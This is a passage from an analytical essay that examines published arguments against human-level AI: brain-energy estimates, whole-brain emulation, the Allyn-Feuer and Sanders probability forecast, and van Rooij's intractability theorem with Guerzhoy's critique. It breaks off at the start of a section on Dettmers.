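Multiplying by the world's population adds almost ten orders of magnitude to the estimate, so the energy requirement would be large even if AI were efficient. If matching one person took 375 watts, a machine three times as capable as all of humanity would need 9 terawatts, more than seven times US generating capacity.

But it isn't clear why a superintelligence should have to match everyone at once. Stiefel and Coggan defined it as a system "significantly more intelligent than humans", which doesn't require it to do the whole world's thinking. They reasonably argued that human achievements are collective, but they multiplied by 8 billion even though they admitted that ten people working together don't produce ten times the output of one. Much of what those brains do is duplicated, such as each child learning to read. If outthinking a research institute of 10,000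 people were enough, the same calculation would give 11 megawatts, a small fraction of what Colossus uses.

The equation assumes that intelligence grows in proportion to power, and nobody knows whether it does, so none of this shows that 11 megawatts would be enough to run a superintelligence. The factor of 3 rests on the same assumption, even though an elephant's brain is about three times as large as ours, but that factor makes little difference to the total.

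Stiefel and Coggan also argued that superintelligence would take a massive, concentrated effort, like those behind nuclear weapons and particle colliders, and that general AI was a niche that attracted less attention than other subfields. The claim about attention was out of date within about three years. Leading companies now aim openly at general AI and spend billions of dollars a year on it.

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so Stiefel and Coggan's conclusion about it remains untested. If one does prove impractical, the energy needed to simulate neurons probably won't be the reason. They also called AI takeover highly unlikely on the same grounds, but their argument offers little reassurance about that because it doesn't limit what a system short of superintelligence could do.

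### Whole-brain emulation in 2026

Simulating a human brain in Blue Brain's level of detail may take roughly 81 terawatts, nearly five times the rate at which humanity used energy in 2010. More efficient chips will lower that figure, but anyone who wants to copy a particular brain faithfully can't just switch to a different algorithm.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulation, which only has to match a brain's outputs, from emulation, which has to produce them through the same internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer well, but it would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary. An emulation of the writer would have the memory, or report that it didn't have it.

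The largest simulations have now reached human scale. In 2013 Markus Diesmann, who led the K computer project, expected human-scale simulation to become possible with computers a hundred times as powerful, which he hoped would arrive within a decade. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. They estimated the connections between regions from brain scans and drew the individual synapses at random. To save memory, they regenerated the synapses when needed instead of storing them. The synapses never change, so the model can't learn. It ran at only about 1% of the nodes' peak speed because so much of the work is looking up synapses and passing tiny messages. Detailed neurons still take far more computing power to simulate. A recent simulation of a mouse's cortex, with just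 9 million detailed neurons, took 145,728 nodes of Japan's Fugaku supercomputer.

Data is a bigger obstacle to brain emulation than computing power. Zanichelli and colleagues found that no one had simultaneously recorded every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams of adult fruit-fly brains, and the cost of mapping has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for *C. elegans* to around $100 for larval zebrafish. Mapping a human brain at $100 per neuron would still cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. No one knows which biological details an emulation has to include, either.

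Simulating a small brain takes little computing power once somebody has mapped it, and a single graphics chip can simulate an insect's nervous system. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), a company blog post, describes a demonstration in March by the San Francisco firm Eon Systems. A model of a fly's 139,255 neurons and roughly 50 million synapses controlled a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. The model had no rules for changing its synapses, so the simulated fly couldn't form memories.

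In November 2026 Stanford researchers announced a plan for a digital twin of the human brain, which they would train on data collected over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether the twin is feasible or would be useful. Even if the twin predicted brain activity well, it would count as an emulation only if it also reproduced the causes of that activity.

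## Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023: running AI will cost more than hiring people

Stiefel and Coggan expressed the brain's advantage in watts, and Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders turned a similar estimate into dollars per hour to compare it with a wage. They wrote *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) for an Open Philanthropy essay contest on the future of AI. Sanders, a physicist by training who worked at OpenAI, called the two of them "very bullish on AI progress" and expected AI to change working life enormously within decades.

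Their forecast was so low partly because the contest defined transformative AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. Because this includes physical work, it is a stricter standard than human-level AI. A machine that outperformed every scientist but cost $1,000 an hour would not meet it, and neither would a cheap one that couldn't do plumbing.

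Allyn-Feuer and Sanders divided the path to 2043 into ten steps. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
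| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

Few of these numbers look extreme. The average step has a 58% chance, and raising that average to 79% would raise the overall probability to 10%. Sanders said the low overall probability came from uncertainty about every step, not from confidence that AI would fail. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the probability by 2100 at 41%.

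### From a brain to an hourly rate

The third step has the lowest probability, and it rests on an estimate of the brain's computation. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed roughly a million FLOP/s for each synapse, based partly on the size of the neural networks that researchers had needed to imitate a single neuron. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the brain comes to 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, close to Dettmers's figure from 2015. An H100, NVIDIA's leading AI chip in 2023, does about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and rented for about $2.50 an hour, so the lower estimate gives

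(10²⁰ / 10¹⁵) × $2.50 = $250,000 per hour.

The higher one gives $2.5 million. To get down to $25, the cost has to fall by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000.

Better chips could supply part of that. Epoch AI had estimated that the computing power a dollar buys in graphics chips doubles about every two and a half years, or grows roughly 250-fold in two decades. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders imagined a future chip, the X100, 100 times as cost-effective as the H100. With such chips, $25 an hour would buy 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, but the software would still have to use only a hundredth to a thousandth of the computation they attributed to the brain. They thought this possible but unlikely.

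Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, was more sceptical of this step than of any other. He saw no reason why matching what a neuron achieves should require a compute-intensive simulation of it, and he pointed to tasks that machines already did well with far less compute. He guessed that driving uses about a tenth of a brain. A self-driving car would then need at least 10¹⁹ FLOP/s by the paper's estimate, or 10,000 H100s drawing seven megawatts. He thought the cars of 2023 had about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At the time, one could reply that those cars didn't drive well enough to count, and Sanders cited self-driving as an example of slow progress. That reply is much harder to defend now that Waymo runs driverless taxis.

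Sanders said he didn't believe that an AI has to simulate neurons precisely, and that he could "pretty easily" be persuaded to lower the estimated requirement somewhat. For example, a neuron's maximum firing rate overstates how much information it sends, and a smaller network might imitate the neuron equally well. He calculated that lowering the requirement by one or two orders of magnitude would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the 16%.

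That would raise the final estimate only from 0.4% to between 0.65% and 0.9%. Even if running costs were certain to fall below $25, the total would be 2.5%. If the first three steps were all certain, giving us clever, fast-learning, cheap AI, the remaining seven would still leave only a 10% chance. Low running costs are the least likely step, but someone who rejects that estimate entirely still has to address the others in the table.

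### Chips, power and robots

The fifth step is about quantity, because AI that costs $25 an hour isn't transformative if there are only enough chips to run a few thousand copies. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered a wide range of possible computing needs and averaged the results to get 46%.

The range matters a great deal if people want a billion AI workers. If each worker needs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, the most that $25 would buy with X100s, a billion would need as much computing power as a trillion H100s provide. Even if X100s were also 100 times as energy-efficient as H100s, they would draw about seven terawatts, twice what the world's power stations generate. But a large current model might need only 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to write 100 tokens a second, by the rough estimate used against Dettmers above. A billion copies would then need half a billion H100s running at 40% of their peak speed, which would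 draw 350 gigawatts, about a tenth of the world's electricity. Epoch AI estimated that the world already had the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s around the end of 2025.

So the third and fifth steps both depend largely on the same unknown, which is how much computation human-level work takes. If it takes little, AI will be cheap and the world will need far fewer chips, but if it takes a lot, both steps will probably fail.

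The paper estimated a 60% chance that robots would be good enough. Christiano thought that sufficiently capable AI could make do with existing robot bodies. Sanders disagreed, arguing that plenty of people would happily steer robots remotely for a dollar an hour, which would provide human-level intelligence at a very low price, yet few companies hired them to do it. He concluded that the robot bodies weren't good enough. Human bodies, by contrast, repair themselves, last for decades and have excellent sensors. This is a good argument about the robots of 2023, though poor connections and the awkwardness of remote control may also have put companies off.

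### Can ten guesses be multiplied?

Many readers objected to the method itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, had described a "multiple-stage fallacy", in which a forecaster lists many stages, gives each a reasonable-sounding probability and multiplies them into a tiny number. This can make almost anything look unlikely, including events that have already happened. Businesses get decent results when they use the same method to estimate how many website visitors will buy something, but they have data on each stage. Nobody has such data for transitions to AGI.

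One way to go wrong is to treat related events as independent. If two events each have a 50% chance and always happen together, the chance of both is 50%, not 25%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew this, and they avoided the simple version of the mistake by making each probability conditional on the steps before it:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A).

Sanders said that their forecast for chip production would have been much lower than 46% without the assumption that cheap, capable AI already existed.

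The formula is correct, but it requires a forecaster to imagine the later steps in a world very different from today's. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave war a 30% chance of derailing progress, largely because China might invade Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips. One critic pointed out that if chip production had already grown massively, Taiwan would probably matter much less. Sanders called this "a great criticism" and agreed that their odds might depend too much on where factories are today.

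Timing causes a similar problem. If the technical steps succeed in 2030, a war in 2038 can't stop them. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave the five possible disruptions a 62% chance of preventing success by 2043, which makes most sense if the technology would otherwise arrive only just in time. Sanders agreed that they had pictured it this way. Someone who expects the technology sooner should therefore raise the probabilities of avoiding each disruption, as well as those of the five technical steps.

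Christiano's objection was different, and making the probabilities conditional doesn't answer it. He compared the paper to someone who wants to know whether the sum of five random quantities will be above average, and who multiplies the chances that each one is. That gives

(1/2)⁵ ≈ 3%,

when the right answer is 50%, because a large surplus in one quantity makes up for a shortfall in another. Better algorithms make up for slow chips in the same way, and smarter AI for clumsy robots. A war or a recession usually adds years to a project, so it prevents success by 2043 only if the project had no years to spare. Sanders replied that they had counted only disruptions bad enough to cause a delay past 2043, and that they had treated computing needs as a range. This meets part of the objection. It still leaves "we have the algorithms" as a separate yes-or-no event, when whether an algorithm is good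 enough depends on how much computation one can afford to give it.

The list also includes five events that could set AI back and none that could push it forward. Another critic added three: an international race like the one to the Moon, an expensive superhuman AI that makes key discoveries, and an economic boom that pours money into the field. If each has a 5% chance of putting AI back on schedule, the probability that at least one does is

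1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%,

and the total goes from 0.4% to about 14%. With only 1% each, it is still above 3%. Sanders thought it "very reasonable" to include such events. A forecast that can rise more than thirtyfold when someone adds three unlikely events shouldn't carry much weight, whichever number one prefers.

Much of this came from a disagreement about how far AI would speed up its own development. Sanders doubted that AI researchers who cost as much as humans would change much. He argued that companies could hire millions of clever people who don't work on AI, but don't, so the limit must be money and chips. A critic replied that an AI employee could work around the clock, would need no office, and could be copied as soon as it had learned something. Sanders agreed that this would help but expected experiments to remain a bottleneck.

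### What an hour of AI work costs

In one sense AI was already cheap when the paper came out. OpenAI charged $60 for a million tokens of GPT-4's output in 2023, so $25 bought over 400,000 tokens, enough text for two or three novels. That output wasn't equivalent to an hour of a good employee's work, but it cost far less than $250,000.

The price of a given level of AI performance has since fallen fast. Epoch AI estimated in March 2025 that the price of reaching a fixed score was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test, with a median of 50. It wasn't sure that the fastest declines would last.

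However, people mostly want the best available model, and the best models now do much more computation per question. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* summarises the philosopher Toby Ord's finding that most of the recent gains in reasoning came from using more computation each time a model is run. This could undermine forecasts based on METR's time horizons. If the tasks that AI can complete get three times longer each year and the cost of completing them also triples, AI stays equally competitive with people. If the cost grows faster, new abilities will be too expensive to use when they first appear.

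Ord (2025), in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, tried to find out which was happening. He used a METR chart that shows how each model's time horizon grows as spending on a task rises. He divided the spending by the time horizon to get an hourly cost, counting the hours a person would need for the task. At their cheapest points, Grok 4 cost $0.40 an hour and OpenAI's o3 cost $40, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Near their limits, Grok 4 cost $13 an hour, GPT-5 cost $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 at its full time horizon of an hour and a half, where it still failed half the time.

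Models with longer time horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord called this "moderate evidence" that hourly costs were rising exponentially, but noted that the chart covered few models and that METR had estimated the costs of the newer OpenAI models from the prices of an older, unusually expensive one.

A later analysis of METR's data reached the opposite conclusion by looking at what individual tasks cost. For each model, it used the tasks that the model had completed and whose length was close to the model's 50% time horizon. On these tasks, the current frontier models cost about 3% as much as a person would have, and the percentage had not risen as models improved. GPT-5, for instance, completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29.

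The two results differ because a model's time horizon depends partly on tasks longer than the horizon itself. To reach a horizon of about two hours, a model has to complete some four-hour and eight-hour tasks, so its budget for each task must be large enough for those. Ord divided that budget by two hours. The later analysis found that this overstated the typical hourly cost by a factor of 9 to 64. It also found that if nobody had spent more than 1/32 of the human cost on any task, time horizons would still have doubled about every three months, almost as fast as with no limit.

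This is the better evidence on what successful work costs, but it has a bias of its own, since models tend to succeed on the tasks that are easy for them. Failures cost money too. Suppose an attempt costs 3% of a person's wage for the task and succeeds half the time, and a person needs a tenth of the original time to check each result. A correct result then costs

(3% + 10%) / 0.5 = 26%

of the human price, and most of that is the checker's wage. If nobody can check the work without redoing it, the AI saves nothing.

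OpenAI's GDPval is a 2025 test built from the work of 44 occupations. OpenAI estimated that models did the tasks for about a hundredth of what experts would charge, but this estimate also left out the cost of supervising and correcting the models. Expert judges rated the best model's work as good as or better than a professional's in just under half of the comparisons.

AI sometimes costs more than people at first and then gets cheaper. ARC Prize, which runs a visual puzzle test, estimated that an early version of o3 cost about $4,500 per puzzle when it scored 88% in December 2024. A person would do one for about $5. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 per puzzle, which was about 390 times cheaper than o3 but still more than a person.

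### Which steps can be judged before 2043

The cost step is the easiest to check, and its main premise looks wrong. For most software tasks that current models can complete, running the AI costs much less than hiring a person, often a tenth as much or less. Nobody could sell this work at current prices if it took the paper's required 10²⁰ FLOP/s, or even a thousandth of that. As in the earlier cases, the requirement might still be right for a faithful simulation of a brain.

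The step hasn't succeeded yet, because it requires that price for nearly all tasks, and AI still can't do some of them at any price. A low hourly rate also matters only if the work is good enough, and when Epoch AI tried leading models on its own work, none met the standard it sets for employees. The abilities still missing may need much more computation. But 16% now looks too low to me, because AI can already do a good part of software engineering at that price.

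The first two steps are harder to settle. Today's algorithms may be enough with more computation and data, or they may need another big idea, and the paper's yes-or-no question doesn't distinguish between these cases. On learning speed, training a model takes months, much less time than educating a person takes. Sanders was more worried about skills that depend on slow real-world feedback. He doubted that thousands of copies of an AI could learn to teach children to swim by trial and error, and noted that companies very rarely hire a chief executive with less than two years' experience. Current models provide little evidence about such skills, because most of their training uses text and tasks that a computer can check.

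Chip production is growing quickly, but whether there will be enough chips for AI to do nearly all work depends on how much computation that work takes. Cheap general-purpose robots don't exist yet. Because the definition includes physical work, a continued lack of them would make the forecast of failure correct even if AI did every office job by 2030. None of the five disruptions has stopped AI in the three and a half years since the paper, which is weak evidence about the next sixteen.

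## Van Rooij and colleagues, 2024: learning human-like behaviour is intractable

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied guesses, whereas Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, and five colleagues offered a mathematical proof. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024), they accepted that thinking is a kind of computation, so a machine could do it in principle. But they claimed to have proved that creating human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". They had a draft out by August 2023, when the web developer Baldur Bjarnason copied its conclusion into his online notes.

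The university's announcement was blunter than the paper. In the version on ScienceBlog, *Team claims human-level AI is impossible*, van Rooij called human-level AI "impossible", and her co-author Olivia Guest said natural resources would run out long before there was enough computing power to create it with machine learning. In the paper, van Rooij and colleagues allow that a human-like machine might exist one day, but call one "astronomically unlikely" within the next few decades.

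Their target is also narrower than human-level AI as defined above, because the machine has to behave as people do. A machine that did every intellectual task well but in an inhuman way would not meet the target. They cared about this because some psychologists had begun to treat AI systems as models of the human mind, or even as substitutes for the people in their experiments.

### Polynomial time, NP-hardness and reductions

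Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size, n. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. When n is 100, n³ is a million steps, which a computer doing a billion steps a second finishes in a millisecond. The same computer would take about 40 trillion years to run an algorithm with 2ⁿ steps. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some polynomial-time algorithm solves it.

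Some problems have solutions that are easy to check but apparently hard to find. It is easy to check a timetable for clashes, for example, but finding one without clashes can take an enormous search. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Most experts believe no such algorithm exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP. It was still open in June 2026, when Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) discussed whether AI might settle it.

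A mathematician can use a reduction to prove that a new problem is hard. A reduction shows that anyone with a fast method for the new problem could use it to solve an old problem quickly. If the old problem has no fast method, neither does the new one.

Van Rooij and her colleagues also had to cover randomised algorithms, which make some choices at random and may occasionally give a wrong answer. Running such an algorithm many times can make errors very rare. Their theorem therefore assumes something slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, namely that randomised algorithms can't solve NP-hard problems in polynomial time either. Most experts believe this too.

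### Dr. Ingenia's task

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer called Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation s with a person's behaviour b in that situation, both written as strings of binary digits. In the paper's illustration, s is 101010101000001 and b is 010101111. Fifteen digits allow 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible situations, and nine allow 512 possible behaviours.

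Van Rooij and colleagues call the engineer's problem AI-by-Learning. Ingenia has a number K, the most memory a program may take up, and can draw as many examples as time allows from a distribution D, which describes how often each situation and behaviour occur. The task is to find a program A, no longer than K, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n).

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ is the subset of behaviours that people might show in situation s, and n is the length of the situation in digits. The left side is the chance that the program does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction on the right is the chance of doing so by picking a behaviour at random. Ingenia only has to find such a program with probability δ(n).

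δ(n) and ε(n) can be tiny but not negligible, meaning that each must stay above 1/nᵈ for some fixed d once n is large. Suppose eight of the 512 behaviours are human-like in every situation, so a random guess is human-like 1.6% of the time. If ε(n) is 1/n², a program for 15-digit situations passes with a score of 2.0%.

Ingenia has other advantages over real engineers. The examples contain no errors, any learning method is allowed, including those not yet invented, and a suitable program is guaranteed to exist. The proof works even if that program runs in polynomial time, so the difficulty lies in finding it. The programming language need only be able to express simple neural networks, logical circuits or similar programs. Even so, according to the paper's Ingenia theorem, AI-by-Learning is intractable.

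Each extra binary digit doubles the number of possible situations. In the university's announcement, van Rooij gives the example of a conversation in which someone recalls a remark from 15 minutes earlier, or from half a lifetime ago. Fifteen minutes of talk at 200 words a minute is 3,000 words. At ten digits per word, enough for a vocabulary of 1,024 words, describing the situation takes 30,000 digits, and there are about 10⁹⁰³¹ possible strings of that length.

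That is Lighthill's combinatorial explosion, which doesn't make learning hard by itself. A program that determines whether a string contains more ones than zeros has just as many possible inputs, but it can learn the rule from a modest number of examples. Van Rooij and her colleagues needed the reduction to show that learning is hard.

### How the proof works

Their old, hard problem is Perfect-vs-Chance. It gives the solver a number k and a source of examples, each of which is a string of n digits with the label 0 or 1. It also guarantees that one of two things is true:

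1. Some efficient program of length k or less predicts every label correctly.
2. No program of length k or less predicts the labels with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

The solver has to determine which case holds. In the second case, the best short program does barely better than a coin toss. If c is 0.5 and n is 10,000, its advantage is at most 1/2¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹.

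The two cases can be hard to tell apart, because the labels may look random to anyone who doesn't know the rule that produced them, as a well-encrypted message does, and there are about 2ᵏ short programs to try. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that the problem is NP-hard.

Suppose, for contradiction, that Ingenia has a polynomial-time learning method M that solves AI-by-Learning. Anyone could then apply M to Perfect-vs-Chance as follows.

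1. Give M the labelled strings, as if the strings were situations and the labels were behaviours, and set K equal to k.
2. Test the program that M produces on fresh examples.
3. Repeat both steps many times and keep the program with the best score.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.

If a perfect program exists, each run of M has a non-negligible probability of finding a program that beats random guessing. Suppose that probability is 1% and success means getting 51% of the labels right. The probability that 500 runs all fail is then only 0.7%. Testing each program on a million fresh examples keeps the typical error from luck to about 0.05 percentage points. If no short program can beat random guessing, M can't produce one, however often it runs.

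The whole procedure takes polynomial time, so it would be a fast randomised solution to an NP-hard problem. Under the standard assumption that there isn't one, M can't exist.

### The same proof for photographs

In November 2024, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto posted a reply, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, in which he argued that the meaning of D changes halfway through van Rooij and her colleagues' argument. When their paper introduces Ingenia, D describes how people behave. In the reduction, M has to learn the labels from Perfect-vs-Chance, which they describe as having "no special connection to human cognition". The appendix requires M to succeed "regardless of the distribution".

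There is no reason to expect a method that learns human behaviour to succeed on these labels, and if it fails there is no contradiction. The contradiction arises only if M can learn from every distribution that a computer can sample in polynomial time, so the theorem rules out only a universal learner of this kind. As Guerzhoy points out, citing a 1984 paper by Leslie Valiant, computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some easily computed functions are too hard to learn from examples.

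Guerzhoy tested the argument by replacing human behaviour with the labels of ImageNet, the photograph collection that Thompson and his colleagues studied. The mathematics stays the same, because the proof uses no facts about people. If it showed that human behaviour is intractable to learn, it would show the same of labelling ImageNet, which neural networks have done well since 2012. Someone might answer that networks managed this even though it is intractable, so Guerzhoy gave an even simpler example. The proof would also imply that it is intractable to learn to sort pictures by whether their average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

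The paper contains a possible answer to the ImageNet example. Van Rooij and her colleagues distinguish narrow tasks such as chess, which have fixed rules, from general abilities such as language and perception, which have to cope with an unlimited range of situations. They also argue that engineers can't build the general abilities one at a time and combine them, because if they could, building the whole would be tractable. But the reduction doesn't use this distinction. It represents every situation as a string of n digits and allows only two behaviours. And the argument about combining parts assumes that the whole is intractable, which is the claim in dispute.

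Guerzhoy's criticism also undermines the claim that a real engineer's task is at least as hard as the one in the theorem. Van Rooij and colleagues based that claim on Ingenia's perfect data and low pass mark, which make Ingenia's task easier. But they also made the task harder in another respect, because a real engineer only has to learn from the one world we live in.

### Hard in the worst case

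Complexity theorists call this a worst-case result. A problem counts as intractable if every fast algorithm fails on some of its cases, even if those cases never come up, so typical cases can still be easy. For example, SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for a list of variables satisfies a set of conditions. It is NP-hard in general, but a computer can solve it quickly if every condition involves at most two variables. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that a particular SAT puzzle is hard just because it is a SAT puzzle. Guerzhoy thinks van Rooij and her colleagues made this kind of mistake about human behaviour.

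Neural networks had already become practical despite a similar theorem. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network of three artificial neurons can fit a given set of examples. The theorem still holds, but engineers can now train networks with billions of parameters because their examples differ from the ones in the proof and they don't need a perfect fit.

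Protein folding is a closer comparison, since it involves both nature and learning. Finding a protein's lowest-energy shape is NP-hard even in simplified models, yet DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of many real proteins accurately. *A Critique of Yudkowsky's Protein Folding Heuristic* explains this by evolution, which kept only proteins that fold reliably, a "tractable island inside an intractable ocean". Human behaviour may also be a tractable special case, because brains produce it and people have to be predictable enough to learn from and live with one another.

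A second gap between the theorem and any practical forecast is that NP-hardness describes what happens as n grows without limit, not how many steps a problem of a given size takes. The paper says that anything beyond "trivially simple" situations will need astronomical resources, but estimating the number of chips or joules would require a running time for a specific n. *10 quick takes about AGI* goes further, arguing that complexity theory has no practical implications for the limits of AI or human abilities because its results are mainly about fully general solutions. That argument applies well to the Ingenia theorem, but it is too strong as a general rule, since good encryption depends on problems that are hard in typical cases.

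Computational Complexity calls the current situation "Optiland", where AI and other advances in computing bring most of the benefits people expected from P = NP while cryptographic codes stay unbroken.

### Could human behaviour be one of the hard cases?

Van Rooij had a partial answer to the objection that D is arbitrary. By Guerzhoy's account, both the paper and one of her posts on X imply that it matters that the proof covers only distributions a computer can sample in polynomial time. If human thought is a tractable computation, human behaviour belongs to that class, but so do many things that people never do. For example, a cryptographic hash function turns text into a string that looks random. A computer can easily produce examples of its output, but a learner that doesn't know the function can't predict the next one. To repair the proof, someone would have to show that human behaviour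 is more like the hash function than like photographs, which would require a mathematical description of human behaviour that nobody has.

One could look for the hard cases inside human behaviour. People can follow almost any algorithm with pen and paper, so some of their behaviour might be the output of an algorithm that nobody can learn from examples. Guerzhoy doubts that this works. People have little working memory, so they write down the steps, and a learner that sees the steps has a much easier job. If the steps are secret, the learner may well fail, just as nobody can learn to predict messages that a person has encrypted with a secret random key, but this kind of failure has no bearing on intelligence. Most complicated procedures that people carry out probably already exist as computer code, which a learner can read.

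The low pass mark makes this repair even harder, because AI-by-Learning requires only a score slightly above chance, averaged over the situations people actually meet. A program that failed at every piece of encryption but did well at small talk would pass easily.

Guerzhoy's last barrier concerns inductive bias, a learning method's built-in preference for some patterns over others. Convolutional networks do well on photographs partly because they are designed on the assumption that nearby pixels are related. No method is best for every distribution, but for any particular computable function there is a method that learns it well. In the extreme case, the method outputs the right program whatever the examples are. That doesn't help an engineer who doesn't know the program. But van Rooij and her colleagues assume that a suitable program exists, so by their own premises some fast method succeeds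 on human behaviour. The theorem leaves open whether engineers can find a good enough one.

### Children and evolution

Children learn to behave like people. Many cognitive scientists, including van Rooij, hold the tractable cognition thesis, which says that people can have only abilities they can carry out in a realistic time with the resources they have. *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* says that a process that needs millions of years and more particles than the universe contains is not a plausible explanation of human thought. Van Rooij and her colleagues list learning as part of cognition. If a child's learning is a tractable computation, then Ingenia may use a copy of it, and that copy can learn human behaviour.

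A defender could reply that evolution gave children brains suited to learning from other people. Children can also ask questions, try things out and notice when they go wrong, whereas Ingenia only has a list of examples. Both points are true, but they explain why the child's task is easier than the worst case, and engineers can use the same help. They can design networks with useful biases and let a program practise.

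Evolution raises the same problem. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, a workshop paper at a 2026 machine-learning conference, Guerzhoy argued that if physical processes produced human minds, and producing them is intractable, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He thinks doubting P ≠ NP would be more reasonable. The dilemma seems too strict to me, because a worst-case theorem doesn't give the probability of a single event. Evolution also had billions of years and, on Winfield's estimates, far more energy than any company can buy. The existence of people therefore shows that the task was possible on Earth, but not that engineers can do it with the time and energy they have.

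### Does current AI pass?

Van Rooij and her colleagues anticipated the objection that AI already seems rather human-like. They replied that anyone who finds an AI very human-like is "not testing it critically enough". They took the theorem to mean that every AI must be wrong in "exponentially many situations". Researchers have indeed often found that a model that does well on a standard test does worse when someone rewrites the questions. But the number of situations an AI gets wrong doesn't show how often it errs. About 10³⁰ situations can be described with 100 binary digits, and a program that gets one in a billion of them wrong still makes about 10²¹ errors.

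Their claim that today's systems don't meet even the theorem's low standard is easier to check. They apply the argument to language separately, so one can test it on chatbots. Nearly all possible strings of words are gibberish, so a random reply has almost no chance of being something a person might say. A chatbot that gave a human-like reply to one message in a thousand would do far better than chance, and current chatbots give them much more often than that. One could still argue that their advantage over chance will vanish as situations get longer without limit, but no test of finite length could settle that.

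So far, the resources a model needs don't appear to grow exponentially with the length of the text it takes in. GPT-3 could take in about 2,000 tokens at once in 2020, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in a million by 2024. At two tokens per word, that is about 40 hours of talk, so recalling a remark from 15 minutes ago is no longer very hard. If the resources needed had doubled with even every hundred extra tokens, this increase would have been impossible. But models use very long texts less reliably than short ones, and they still can't hold half a lifetime of conversations at once.

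The Ingenia theorem looks sound, given the standard assumptions. The premise that connects it to human behaviour has no proof and little support, so the theorem gives no reason to expect machine learning to fall short. Whether a fully human-like machine will appear within a few decades remains open. Van Rooij and her colleagues were right that nobody has proved human-level AI inevitable, and Guerzhoy agrees.

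Guerzhoy's 2026 paper lists a version of his critique as published that year in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. He classifies van Rooij's argument as one about learnability, which holds that a machine could produce human-level language but couldn't learn to do so from a feasible amount of data. He finds that a surprising number of other objections to language models make the same claim, all without proof. He also praises van Rooij and her colleagues for stating their argument precisely enough for others to find the flaw.

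In a later preprint, van Rooij and Guest still cite the 2024 paper as showing that scaling AI up to human-level cognition is intractable. The preprint is mainly about whether AI models explain the mind. A Radboud University news item about the article compares the models to tide tables, which people used long before they knew what causes tides. The comparison is a good argument against treating a model's success as an explanation of how people think. But tide tables do predict the tides, and AI-by-Learning requires only prediction.

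## Dettmers, 2025: hardware has stopped improving

Tim Dettmers's second argument against human-level AI depends almost entirely on how much faster computers can get, whereas the Ingenia theorem would hold at any speed. When he made the argument, he was a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI. He was known for his work on quantization, which means storing a model's numbers in fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper machines. In *My Journey Towards Coding Agents*, Dettmers (2026) recalls abandoning that work in August 2024, partly because efficiency research was bringing diminishing returns.

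Dettmers published *Why AGI Will Not Happen* on 10 December 2025. His 2015 post had estimated how much computation a brain does and how long computers would take to catch up. The new essay contains no such estimate and argues that the supply of computing power is about to stop growing, however much computation human-level AI requires.

### Why the supply should stop

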